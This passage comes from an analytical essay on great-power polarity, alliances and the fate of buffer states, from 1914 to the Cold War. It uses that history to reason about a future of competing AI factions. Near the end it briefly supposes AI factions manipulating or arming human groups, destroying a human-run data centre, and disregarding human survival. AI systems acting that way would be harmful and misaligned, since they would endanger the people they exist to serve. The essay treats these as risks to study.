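The record of which power started each war is less affected by these problems. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest started none. The article's explanation is that the second-strongest power has the most to gain from removing the strongest, and knows that the weakest is unlikely to help the strongest for fear of being left alone with it.

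### Disputed cases and nuclear weapons

Scholars often disagree about how many powers a system had. A review by the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) project found that one analysis classified the world of 1919 as dominated by one power, another as evenly multipolar and a third as unevenly multipolar. Haas described eighteenth-century Hawaii as a system of three powers, but *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts four. Some authors count China as a third power in the later Cold War.

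Measuring national strength is also difficult. The main Correlates of War index uses measures such as population and steel production, and by that index China overtook the United States in the 1990s, which few observers would accept. With so few cases of bipolarity, reclassifying one or two periods can change the result.

To deal with the disagreement, *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) used several classifications, including those of Mearsheimer and Levy, to study the risk of war between pairs of states. It controlled for factors such as democracy and trade, and found that systems with one dominant power were the most peaceful and multipolar systems the least. That is evidence against Deutsch and Singer, who expected the risk within each pair to fall as the number of powers grew. But in most accounts of modern history, there were several powers at first, then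 two after 1945, then one after 1991, so anything that made the world gradually more peaceful would produce the same ranking.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious possibility, since they arrived at almost the same time as the two superpowers. Separating their effects would require a modern two-power system without nuclear weapons, or a long period with several nuclear powers of similar strength. The older two-power systems help a little, because at most a few decades of the 1,015 years studied can belong to the nuclear age, and the two powers still fought a central war every 31 to 35 years. Having two powers was not enough to keep the peace in those systems, so nuclear weapons may well deserve more of the credit for the peace during the Cold War.

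The peace may also have been partly luck. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the historical average at one or two very large wars per century. If such wars start at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of having none in t years is

e⁻ʳᵗ.

The chance of no such war during the roughly 45 years of the Cold War is 64 per cent if the average rate is one per century, and 41 per cent if it is two. A peace of that length would therefore not be surprising even if neither nuclear weapons nor the number of powers made any difference. Braumoeller thought it would take another 70 to 75 years without such a war to show that the underlying rate had changed.

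Deaths are harder still to compare, because a few wars account for so many of them. Clauset (2020) describes the finding of an earlier researcher, Lewis Fry Richardson, that the sizes of wars between 1820 and 1945 follow a power law. Above some minimum size, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to

x⁻ᵃ,

where a is greater than 1. If a were 1.5, for example, wars that kill between 10 and 100 million people would be about a third as common as wars that kill between 1 and 10 million. Each would be about ten times as deadly, so together they would cause about three times as many deaths.

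A comparison of war deaths in periods with two great powers and periods with several depends mostly on when the one or two largest wars happened. Both world wars began when there were several great powers, so multipolarity looks far deadlier. A nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have reversed that ranking in a few days.

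## Historical cases from Europe, the Cold War and Greece

From 1871 to 1914, Europe's great powers fought no wars against one another. Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia remained the six great powers throughout, but their alignments changed from overlapping agreements into two blocs. The period is a rare case of blocs forming and hardening while the number of powers stayed constant.

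### How the two blocs formed

Germany defeated France in 1871 and took Alsace and part of Lorraine, making France a lasting enemy. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, wanted to keep France from finding an ally, so he had to stay on good terms with both Austria-Hungary and Russia, despite their rivalry.

In October 1879 Germany and Austria-Hungary promised to help each other if Russia attacked. If France alone attacked Germany, Austria-Hungary only had to stay neutral, so Germany promised more than it received. Bismarck saw that a weaker ally might draw Germany into a war. In the 1880s he made clear that Germany would fight only if Austria-Hungary had cleared its actions with Berlin beforehand and Russia had attacked without provocation (Kronenbitter 2019, *Alliance System 1914*).

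Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1882, after France had seized Tunisia, which Italy wanted. In 1887 Bismarck signed a secret agreement with Russia, the Reinsurance Treaty, but he also helped Britain reach agreements with Italy and Austria-Hungary to contain Russia in the eastern Mediterranean. Only France had no partner. Wayman would probably call this arrangement "cluster multipolar".

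Bismarck's alliance system did not last long after his dismissal in 1890. His successors let the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia lapse. A tariff dispute and a German ban on Russian state loans had already damaged relations, while France had money to lend and an army on Germany's other border. The French and Russian general staffs signed a military convention in 1892, which became an alliance in January 1894. If any member of the Triple Alliance mobilised, France and Russia would mobilise all their forces at once, without consulting each other. France would send 1.3 million men against Germany and Russia 700,000 to 800,000, so that Germany would have to fight in the west and the east at the same time. Bismarck's conditions had given Germany time to judge whether a quarrel was worth a war, but the Franco-Russian convention left very little time for that.

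| Year | Partners | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Germany, Austria-Hungary | Fight together if Russia attacks either |
| 1882 | Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy | Support Italy or Germany against a French attack; fight together if two great powers attack any member |
| 1887 | Germany, Russia | Neutrality in most wars; lapsed in 1890 |
| 1894 | France, Russia | Fight together if Germany attacks either |
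| 1904 | Britain, France | Settlement of colonial disputes, with no promise to fight |
| 1907 | Britain, Russia | Settlement of disputes in Asia, with no promise to fight |

The two blocs were looser than their treaties suggest. Italy and Austria-Hungary, though allies, built warships against each other in the early 1900s. Italy also sought British, French and Russian support for its colonial plans. Romania had joined the Triple Alliance in 1883 but was drifting away from it by 1914. Kronenbitter concludes that leaders took greater risks in a crisis because they were unsure that their allies would stand by them, not because the alliances were rigid.

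### Four crises without a great-power war

In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco, partly to show the French that British friendship was worth little. But at the Algeciras conference the next year, only Austria-Hungary firmly supported Germany, and Britain and France drew closer.

Austria-Hungary caused the next crisis in 1908 by annexing Bosnia. Russia objected, but it was still recovering from its defeat by Japan, and France gave it only lukewarm support. Russia yielded in March 1909 after a sharp German demand. When Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir in 1911, Russia gave France only lukewarm support. Britain warned Germany publicly, and Germany gave up its claims in Morocco in return for part of the French Congo.

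In 1912 and 1913 the Balkan states took most of the Ottoman Empire's remaining European territory and then fought over it. Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army to limit Serbia's gains. Russia kept a year's worth of conscripts in service past their discharge date. But an emergency review found that Russia lacked the supplies for a war, and Russian leaders believed Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary. The great powers' ambassadors met in London and agreed on new borders.

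Mombauer (2018) writes in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* that great powers usually settled disputes through conferences and mediation, and cites the view that alliances generally restrained war before 1914. Earlier crises support that view. France held Russia back in 1909 by offering it little support, Russia did the same to France in 1911, and Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912.

However, a government that had shown restraint for lack of support wanted firmer promises from its ally the next time, and the ally had reason to give them. Christensen and Snyder trace this change in France. After 1911 French leaders expected a war with Germany sooner or later, and they came to fear being without Russia more than being drawn into a Balkan quarrel. In 1912 the French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was reacting too weakly to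 Austria-Hungary. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the western powers had a reason to avoid war because they depended heavily on trade with one another. But in trying to make their alliances more credible, they gave the initiative to eastern partners that had weaker economic reasons for restraint.

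### July and August 1914

On 28 June 1914 the Bosnian Serb nationalist Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though the Serbian government had not approved it. The next day Austria-Hungary's chief of staff Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf demanded mobilisation against Serbia. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister Leopold von Berchtold first wanted to know what Germany would do.

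The German ambassador in Vienna at first advised against hasty steps. Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote in the margin of his report that this was none of the ambassador's business. On 5 July Wilhelm promised Austria-Hungary Germany's full support, even in a war with Russia, and urged it to act soon. Two days later the Austro-Hungarian ministers decided to provoke a war with an ultimatum that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, disagreed. The ministers then waited for more than two weeks, partly because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest. They also wanted Poincaré, by then the French president, to leave St Petersburg before the ultimatum arrived, so that he and the tsar could not discuss it in person.

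| Date | Event | Commitment involved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Germany promised Austria-Hungary full support | Alliance of 1879, without Bismarck's conditions |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands | German promise of 5 July |
| 25 July | Serbia accepted most of the demands; Russia decided on its first military preparations | Russian support for Serbia, without an alliance |
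| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia | German promise of 5 July |
| 30 July | The tsar approved general mobilisation for the next day | Russian support for Serbia |
| 1 August | Germany declared war on Russia; France and Germany mobilised | Alliances of 1879 and 1894 |
| 2 August | Britain agreed to protect the French coast | Informal naval arrangement with France |
| 3 August | Germany declared war on France; Italy declared itself neutral | Alliance of 1882, which Italy said did not apply |
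| 4 August | Germany invaded Belgium; Britain declared war on Germany | Guarantee of Belgian neutrality, 1839 |
| 6 August | Austria-Hungary declared war on Russia | Alliance of 1879 |

Formal alliances were a poor guide to who would fight in 1914. Russia had no alliance with Serbia, and Britain had none with France or Russia, yet both went to war. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary for 32 years and stayed out.

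Britain's position mattered most because nobody was sure of it. The German government thought British neutrality was possible, even likely. LibreTexts' *July Crisis* dates the German chancellor's first attempt to restrain Austria-Hungary to 29–30 July, after the war with Serbia had begun and he had realised that Britain would probably fight. An earlier British commitment might have made Germany more cautious. But the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared that it would also make France and Russia readier to risk war, and the cabinet was divided in any case. A promise of support can deter an opponent but also embolden the country it protects, so a power that must influence both has no safe choice. This problem is much harder to avoid among several powers than between two.

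### Did allies drag one another into the war?

The war plans give good support to Christensen and Snyder's explanation that the powers chain-ganged because they expected attack to succeed quickly. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for a rapid defeat of France before Russia could finish mobilising, which turned any war with Russia into a war with France as well. It also left few German troops in the east, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary to keep the Russians busy. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had planned to defend against France and make only a limited attack on Russia. Under his plan, a war over the Balkans might have stayed in eastern Europe.

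Russian planning changed in the same direction. Around 1910 Russian officers refused to attack Germany before their army was ready. They later agreed to attack early because they feared that France would collapse within weeks and leave Russia alone. Archival research found that France had not made its loans to Russia conditional on this change, so the loans do not explain it. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had fully mobilised and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

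By contrast, the Channel and the fleet protected Britain from a quick defeat, and its promises to its partners were the vaguest. It initially planned to send an expeditionary force of only about four divisions. This fits the theory well, although geography alone might have made Britain cautious, whatever it believed about attack and defence.

Dominic Tierney argues in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* that the outbreak of the First World War was not caused by allies dragging one another into it against their wider interests. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* (2011) that they had never claimed it was. Their theory concerns why the war spread across the continent, not why it began.

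The events of July 1914 support Tierney's account of how the war broke out. If Austria-Hungary had been dragging Germany into war, Germany should have tried to restrain it, but the Kaiser reprimanded his own ambassador for doing so. Germany was also at war with Russia five days before Austria-Hungary was, though the quarrel had been Austria-Hungary's. German leaders saw an advantage in a Balkan crisis because Austria-Hungary would certainly take part, which had been doubtful in the disputes over Morocco. Some French officials had reasoned the same way about Russia. In both blocs, then, a power might prefer to fight over its ally's quarrel because that was the surest way to get the ally to fight too.

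The alliances may still have contributed to the outbreak. Austria-Hungary asked for German support before it decided to provoke Serbia, and it might not have gone ahead without that support. Germany's promise made its ally bolder. This differs from chain-ganging because it depends on a strong power's willingness to encourage a weaker one.

### Fear of Russia's growth

There is strong evidence that Germany had a preventive motive for war. Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways, and Germany's military leaders told the politicians that they could defeat Russia now but not in a few years. They had often argued for war "the sooner the better". In Vienna, Berchtold told the other ministers on 7 July that war with Russia was unavoidable in the long run and that it was best to act before their enemies grew stronger.

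Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was preparing for a military victory but also gambling on a diplomatic one. He thought Germany would gain from the crisis if Russia fought before it was ready. If Russia instead abandoned Serbia, or France refused to support Russia, the alliance against Germany might break up.

Fearon's condition for preventive attack helps explain the gamble. Suppose German leaders thought their chance of winning was 60 per cent in 1914 and would soon fall to 20 per cent. War would then be worth starting if they expected it to destroy less than about 29 per cent of what was at stake. A short war might have met that condition, but the actual war did not. The belief in a quick victory therefore supports both this explanation and Christensen and Snyder's.

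Fatalism made matters worse. Mombauer finds that every great-power government feared a major European war was inevitable soon. A government that still hopes for peace must weigh the destruction of war against the danger of waiting. A government that is sure war is coming expects the destruction either way, so even a small expected decline in its power is a reason to fight at once.

A serious objection to the preventive explanation is that Germany passed up a much better opportunity to attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home. A defender could reply that Russia's recovery was still uncertain then, so Germany had less reason to fear the future. That year's dispute was also over Morocco, where Germany could not count on Austria-Hungary. These points only partly answer the objection, because German generals did expect Russia to recover.

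Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the 1912 crisis and encouraged it in the 1914 crisis, although the same powers belonged to the same two blocs both times. Neither the number of powers nor the number of blocs can explain that difference. But by 1914 Russia's new army programme, due for completion in 1917, was closer to taking effect. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory, and its population had grown from about 3 million to 4.5 million. The assassination then gave Austria-Hungary an opportunity that its leaders might not get again.

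Russia's growth also made Germany want to fight early. But it helped hold Russia's own side together, because France and Britain feared what a victorious Russia might do to them if they had deserted it.

Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame. Mombauer quotes Christopher Clark's remark that there is a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character", but she assigns more responsibility to Vienna and Berlin, where leaders rejected mediation. Harrison (2014) treats the idea of an inadvertent war as a myth and finds foresight and calculation in the decisions that led to it. The evidence suggests that Germany accepted the risk of war mostly because it feared decline, and that the alliances and offensive war plans do more to explain why the fighting spread so far and so fast.

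### The 1930s

Two decades later Germany again threatened to dominate Europe, and this time its opponents waited for one another to act. Joseph Stalin had said in 1925 that if war came, the Soviet Union should enter it last and decide the outcome. In 1939 he still expected France and Britain to hold out against Germany for a long time. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled how shocked Stalin was when France collapsed in 1940.

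By then, waiting had clearly left Britain and France worse off. In September 1938, when they let Hitler take the border regions of Czechoslovakia, the Czechoslovak army had 34 divisions behind strong fortifications. Defeating it would have occupied most of the German army and left only eight German divisions facing France.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35 |
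| Bunkers on Germany's western line | 517 | 11,283 |
| Czechoslovak divisions opposing Germany | 34 | 0 |

France nevertheless stayed out in 1938 and declared war in 1939. Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to Britain, which offered no help in 1938 and a growing army in 1939. Each country also tried to shift the burden of defence to the other. French leaders left the route through Belgium open rather than extend the Maginot Line to the sea, because a completed line might have let Britain leave the fighting to them. The British war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, wanted to rule out sending any troops so that France would have to complete the line itself.

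Christensen and Snyder blame an excessive faith in defence, but some of that faith looks like an excuse. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that an attack on Germany's western line would be slow and bloody, but he told the British prime minister that a joint attack would certainly succeed. Gamelin evidently adjusted his estimate to suit his audience, so his statements are weak evidence that beliefs about defence caused the policy.

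In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), the political scientist Randall Schweller counts a state as a pole only if it has at least half the strength of the strongest state. By that standard, the three poles on the eve of the Second World War were Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, while Britain and France belonged to a second rank. British and French caution then looks less like free riding among equals and more like a result of weakness, since they could not have stopped Germany alone.

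Schweller's count also better explains the pact Hitler and Stalin signed in August 1939. Two of the three poles wanted to change Europe's borders and the third was standing aside, so the two could divide the countries between them. They cooperated for 22 months, until Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the danger that one partner will later turn on the other keeps them from allying. Stalin foresaw this danger, but he counted on France and Britain to wear Germany down first.

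The tripolar reading depends heavily on how one measures strength. In 1939 the United States had enormous industrial capacity but an army of fewer than 200,000 men, and it stayed out of Europe's conflicts. It counted as a pole mainly because of its potential military power. Hitler took that potential into account, since he hoped to control Europe before the United States was ready to intervene.

### The Cold War

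The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin in 1948 and again between 1958 and 1961, and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They never fought an open war. Soviet pilots fought American pilots in the Korean War, but both governments kept this quiet, which helped prevent escalation.

For roughly the first decade of the Cold War, bipolarity existed without mutual nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and could not threaten much of the United States with nuclear attack until the middle or late 1950s. The two superpowers still stayed at peace during the Berlin blockade and, apart from secret air combat, during the Korean War. This is a point in favour of bipolarity, although the Soviet Union was exhausted after 1945 and already had reason to fear American bombs.

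The same decade is hard for theories of preventive war to explain. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs that it was certain to lose, and only one serious rival, so by Copeland's reasoning it had an unusually strong motive to attack, yet it did not. American leaders may have doubted that they could win easily, since a few dozen atomic bombs would not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe.

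The Cuban crisis offers another way to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of bipolarity. Fear of nuclear war made both leaders eager to settle, and having only two powers made a settlement easier to reach. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles without asking Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey without asking the Turkish government. Fidel Castro was furious but could do nothing. Germany in 1914 would have found it much harder to trade away an Austro-Hungarian interest. Waltz was therefore probably right that the leader of an unequal alliance has more freedom to make peace.

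Nuclear rivals outside a two-power system have also fought only limited wars. The Soviet Union and China fought along their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999. On the whole, nuclear weapons seem to have done more than bipolarity to prevent a major war, while bipolarity mainly made crises easier to manage.

The way the Cold War ended surprised most theorists. The Soviet Union was in decline and had a single main rival, but it gave up its empire in eastern Europe instead of fighting for it. Richard Ned Lebow's *The long peace, the end of the cold war, and the failure of realism* (1994) argues that theories based on the distribution of power explained this only after it happened. Lebow thinks that leaders who feared the consequences of unrestrained rivalry set out to change the relationship. Nuclear weapons probably made that choice safer, because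 a declining power that could still destroy any invader had less to fear from decline than Germany did in 1914.

### Athens and Sparta

Greece in the fifth century BC had two leading powers, Athens and Sparta, but no nuclear weapons. The two had fought together against Persia. Athens then built a naval empire, while Sparta led a rival league of land powers. They fought each other from about 460 and made peace in the winter of 446–445. Their treaty, the Thirty Years' Peace, lasted about 14 years. It divided most of Greece into two alliances and provided for arbitration of disputes.

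Thucydides, who lived through the Peloponnesian War, wrote that its truest cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this created in Sparta. Scholars have often read this as an early account of preventive war. Taxiarchi's *The Impact of Thucydides on Postwar Realist Thinking and Its Critique* collects several objections. Athens had become a leading power some forty years earlier, and Sparta had done little to stop it. Sparta decided on war only when Athens began to encroach on Spartan allies. Sparta also misjudged the balance of power, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was responding carefully to a decline it had measured.

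The role of allies is equally strong evidence against the view that a bipolar system avoids the alliance problems of a multipolar one. The war grew out of a quarrel between Corinth, an important ally of Sparta, and Corcyra, a neutral city with one of the three largest fleets in Greece. Athens feared that Corinth would seize that fleet, so it made a defensive alliance with Corcyra in 433. Corinth then pressed Sparta to act and hinted that it might otherwise look for other allies. According to Thucydides, Corinth had argued against intervening when Samos rebelled against Athens in 440, and the peace had held. Corinth therefore urged restraint in one crisis and action in the next, as Germany did in 1912 and 1914.

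Waltz could reply that Greece lacked the wide gap his argument assumes between the top two powers and the rest, because a third city's navy could tip the balance. This defence is fair but narrows his claim considerably. Powers outside Greece could also affect the contest between its two strongest cities, as Persia did when it later paid for the fleet with which Sparta defeated Athens.

### How long the standoffs lasted and how they ended

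The long peace among several powers before 1914 and the Cold War between two lasted almost equally long.

| Standoff | Leading powers | Length without open war between them | End | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1871–1914 | Six | 43 years | General war | About 10 million soldiers killed, besides millions of civilians |
| Europe, 1918–39 | Several, or three on Schweller's count | 21 years | General war | More than 60 million deaths worldwide |
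| Cold War | Two | 44 years | Soviet withdrawal and collapse | No open war between the superpowers |
| Athens and Sparta | Two | 14 years | War between the two alliances | 27 years of war, with an interrupted truce |

The Cold War lasted 44 years, whether one counts from 1945 to 1989 or from 1947 to 1991. Its length differs by 30 years from that of the other bipolar case, but by only one year from that of the peace before 1914. Durations this variable provide little evidence about the effect of the number of powers.

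A rough test gives the same answer. The two-power standoffs lasted 58 years in total and ended in one war, and the others lasted 64 years and ended in two. If war were equally likely in every year, whatever the number of powers, the chance that at most one of the three wars fell in the two-power years would be slightly more than half. Adding Europe's earlier peace among several powers, about 39 years from 1815 to the Crimean War, hardly changes the result. These famous cases are also not a fair sample, because historians remember standoffs that were unusually long or ended unusually badly.

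None of the four cases ended in a merger. Three ended in war, and the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union withdrew from the contest and then broke apart. This peaceful end makes bipolar balances look less destructive, but the Cold War was also the only case in which both sides could have destroyed each other within hours.

The wars lasted so long partly because attackers had expected them to be short. Thucydides reports that the Spartans expected to defeat Athens by burning its farmland for a few years, but the Athenians could shelter behind their walls and import food by sea. In 1914 armies that had planned for victory within weeks found that they could not break through but that stopping was too dangerous. France made the opposite mistake in 1940. It expected a long war, but its defences failed so quickly that Germany gained the resources of most of western Europe, which gave it the means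 to attack the Soviet Union a year later.

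## How weaker parties fare when stronger ones hold each other in check

People living among AI factions would be in much the same position as small countries between great powers. Some small countries have kept their independence for generations because no strong neighbour would let another take them. Others disappeared when their neighbours found it easier to divide them up than to fight over them.

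### Poland and Belgium

In the eighteenth century, Poland was one of Europe's largest but weakest states. A single member of its parliament could block any law, and foreign governments bribed members to do so. Russia dominated the country and preferred to keep it whole. But when Russia began to win a war against the Ottoman Empire, Austria threatened to intervene. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that all three powers take land from Poland instead, so that none would fall behind the others. In 1772 they took almost a third of its territory.

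Poland then tried both kinds of balancing. It allied with Prussia in 1790, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that strengthened its government. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia refused to help Poland and took a share of the second partition in 1793. After a Polish uprising, the three powers divided the rest in 1795, and Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

Belgium did much better. In 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia promised to respect its independence and neutrality. Britain had the strongest reason to keep the promise, because it did not want a rival to hold the coast opposite its own. But in 1866 the French ambassador gave Bismarck a draft treaty under which Prussia would help France take Belgium. This was the sort of bargain that had destroyed Poland, but Bismarck kept the draft and had it published in London when France and Prussia went to war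 in 1870. Britain then promised each side that it would fight alongside it if the other invaded Belgium, and neither invaded.

The guarantee failed after 75 years, when German generals decided that they could not defeat France quickly without crossing Belgium. The German army killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians in the first weeks and occupied most of the country for four years. Belgium recovered its independence because its protectors won the war.

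Several great powers surrounded both countries, so the number of powers cannot explain the difference. Each of Poland's neighbours wanted Polish land and could take a share. Belgium had a protector that wanted nobody to take the country and was strong enough to make the other powers hesitate.

### The division of Africa

In 1880 European states ruled only a small part of Africa. By 1914 they ruled nearly all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming coasts and on free trade in the Congo basin, and no African ruler took part.

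The colonial powers were rivals between 1815 and 1914, but Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that no European state conquered territory from another's formally established colonies in that period. In the previous hundred years, competition for colonies had played a part in about 14 per cent of the wars between European powers. Goettlich attributes the change to rules that Europeans applied among themselves as "civilised" nations and denied to everyone else. The spread of free trade also gave them less reason to seize each other's markets.

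Britain and France came closest to a colonial war in 1898, when a small French expedition reached Fashoda on the upper Nile shortly before a much larger British and Egyptian force. Britain had just destroyed the Mahdist state in Sudan and claimed its land by right of conquest. It also had Egypt declare that Egyptian claims there had never lapsed. Britain and France each tried to show that they had not violated the other's territory. The two commanders met peacefully, and France later withdrew, but the Sudanese had no say in the dispute.

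Africans did influence where some borders ran, though this was much less than a say in who would rule. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, show that Europeans negotiated with African rulers to obtain treaties and learn where existing frontiers ran. Paine and colleagues find that these frontiers directly affected 62 per cent of the borders between pairs of colonies or states.

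Ethiopia stayed independent for longer because it could fight. Its emperor, Menelik II, bought modern rifles from competing European suppliers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Few other African rulers could do the same. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of the continent, which removed one of the main benefits that weaker parties can get from rivalry among stronger ones.

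Weaker countries sometimes fared worse with several strong powers nearby than with one. Menon and Snyder, in *Buffer zones*, connect the scramble for Africa with the decline of British naval dominance, which had let Britain influence the region indirectly. Poland, too, had stayed whole while Russia alone controlled it. A power without close competitors can safely leave a weaker country in place and influence its government, but this becomes risky once others might take the country first.

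### Clients and neutrals in the Cold War

When two superpowers competed for allies, a weaker government could sometimes get aid in return for its friendship. Communist Yugoslavia received American food and weapons after it broke with Stalin in 1948. Egypt bought arms from the Soviet bloc in 1955. The following year the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later helped pay for it instead. Egypt still received American wheat in later years. In 1961 Yugoslavia, Egypt and India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members tried to stay out of both blocs.

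These governments could bargain because they could plausibly move closer to either side. But when Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops installed a new government, and the United States did not risk a war to stop them. Weaker parties thus had the most room to bargain where neither superpower had firm control.

Aid to a government did not always help its people. In Zaire, the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko had American support and faced little danger of foreign conquest. Tanisha Fazal (2022) notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that Mobutu therefore had little need for a strong army and could concentrate on enriching himself. American support dwindled after the Cold War, and rebels overthrew him in 1997.

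Other countries, such as Korea and Vietnam, became Cold War battlefields. In Angola, the Soviet Union and Cuba backed the government, while the United States and South Africa backed its opponents. Fazal describes South Africa's involvement in the 1980s as an effort to prolong the war and weaken the government. Outsiders in such a war need only keep their rival from winning, and they can do this for a long time when most of those killed are not their own people. AI factions deterred from attacking each other directly might arm or manipulate human groups in the same way.

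### Fazal's evidence on buffer states

These cases are famous partly because their outcomes were dramatic. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) makes a systematic comparison, in which a state "dies" when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Buffer states lie between two rivals. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone, but neither can convincingly promise to, and each fears that the other will take it first.

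Fazal used event history analysis to estimate the risk that a state will die at a given time if it has survived until then. The analysis controlled for power, alliances and changes after the Second World War. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, while a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945.

Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on Fazal's article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, 35 of them violent. The annual risk of violent death was about 2.4 times as high for buffer states as for other states, and the risk of death of any kind was about 3.1 times as high. After 1945 the risk of violent death fell to about 6 per cent of its earlier level. The notes may contain mistakes, but these figures agree with Fazal's stated conclusions.

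If an ordinary state had a 0.3 per cent chance of violent death each year, and a buffer state had 2.4 times that chance, the ordinary state would have a 14 per cent chance of dying within 50 years and the buffer a 30 per cent chance. A position between rivals is therefore dangerous, but most buffers would survive that long.

*When States Die* (Valeriano and Benthuysen, 2012) offers a different explanation, based on the finding that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. Buffers may die because they lie where many states dispute the same land, and the rivalry around them may matter less. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (Lemke, 2025), a book chapter, tests both explanations on new data that include groups that held territory without international recognition. The results strongly support Fazal's explanation and give no support to the one about disputes.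 They also show that buffers are more likely to lose their wars, which accounts for some of their deaths.

One likely reason power made so little difference is that a small state's strength matters only relative to its neighbours'. A country that grows from 2 to 4 per cent of its neighbour's strength is still not safe. Ethiopia's victory in 1896 is compatible with this, since Italy sent only a small part of its strength to Africa. Italy returned with far more in 1935 and conquered the country.

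Nor does Fazal's study compare two rivals with several. Its logic can be extended to that question with a simple example. Suppose each rival values an untouched buffer at 3, seizing it alone at 2, sharing in a partition at 1, and getting nothing while others take it at 0. If Q is the chance that at least one other rival will move, leaving the buffer alone is worth 3(1 − Q) and moving is worth 2(1 − Q) + Q. Moving is better when

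Q > 1/2.

When two rivals could each move against a weaker party, each does so only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to move. With more rivals, each needs to think only that at least one of the others is more likely than not to move. If their chances of moving are independent, this takes about a 29 per cent chance for each of the others when there are three rivals, and about 16 per cent when there are five. More rivals therefore make a scramble easier to start, unless one of them punishes whoever moves first, as Britain did on Belgium's behalf.

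### What protected the survivors

| Weaker party | Stronger powers involved | What they wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1772–95 | Three neighbours | Land that they could divide | No independent state for 123 years |
| Belgium, 1839–1914 | Five guarantors | Britain wanted to keep its rivals out | Neutral for 75 years, then invaded |
| Ethiopia, 1890–1936 | Several colonial powers | Italy wanted control; others sold weapons | Beat Italy once, fell 40 years later |
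| Yugoslavia, 1948–91 | Two superpowers | Each wanted to limit the other's influence | Independent, with foreign aid |
| Angola, 1975–91 | Two superpowers | Each backed one side | Independent, but at war |

The survivors mostly benefited from a strong power's wish to deny them to a rival. A later book, Fazal's *State Death*, likewise concludes that buffers survive only in rare cases where something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives. But denial is a weak form of protection. Britain could keep Belgium's coast out of hostile hands only by keeping Belgium independent, whereas an AI faction could keep a human-run data centre from its rival by blowing it up.

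Diplomatic recognition also helped. According to Fazal, African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries lost their independence more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries where those powers kept embassies and consulates. The embassies may have reflected respect for these countries more than they protected them, but a government with a permanent diplomatic channel could at least learn what stronger powers were planning and object in time.

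After 1945 recognition spread to nearly every state, and the rule against conquest became part of the United Nations Charter. Fazal attributes much of the fall in state deaths to this rule, along with nuclear weapons, growing trade and the rivalry between two superpowers that could replace other countries' governments without moving borders. The number of powers cannot be the main reason, since conquest stayed rare for three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to a summary by PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, Lemke's wider findings show that the rule protected unrecognised groups even more than it protected states.

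None of these studies measures what happened to people. Poles went on living under three empires after 1795, and about half of all states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, especially where their people resisted. By contrast, a few of the states that survived the Cold War, such as North and South Korea, lost a large part of their population in proxy wars. A society that loses control of its affairs may recover when the balance among the strong changes, if its members survive. People might not have that chance if AI factions had no use for them.

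### The chance of having one AI on humanity's side

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one mainly because some of them might be aligned, meaning that their goals fit humanity's. In their example, each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single AI won, humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, while a very large population of AIs would almost certainly include some allies.

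Rivalries among a few powers lie between these extremes. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n factions is aligned is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

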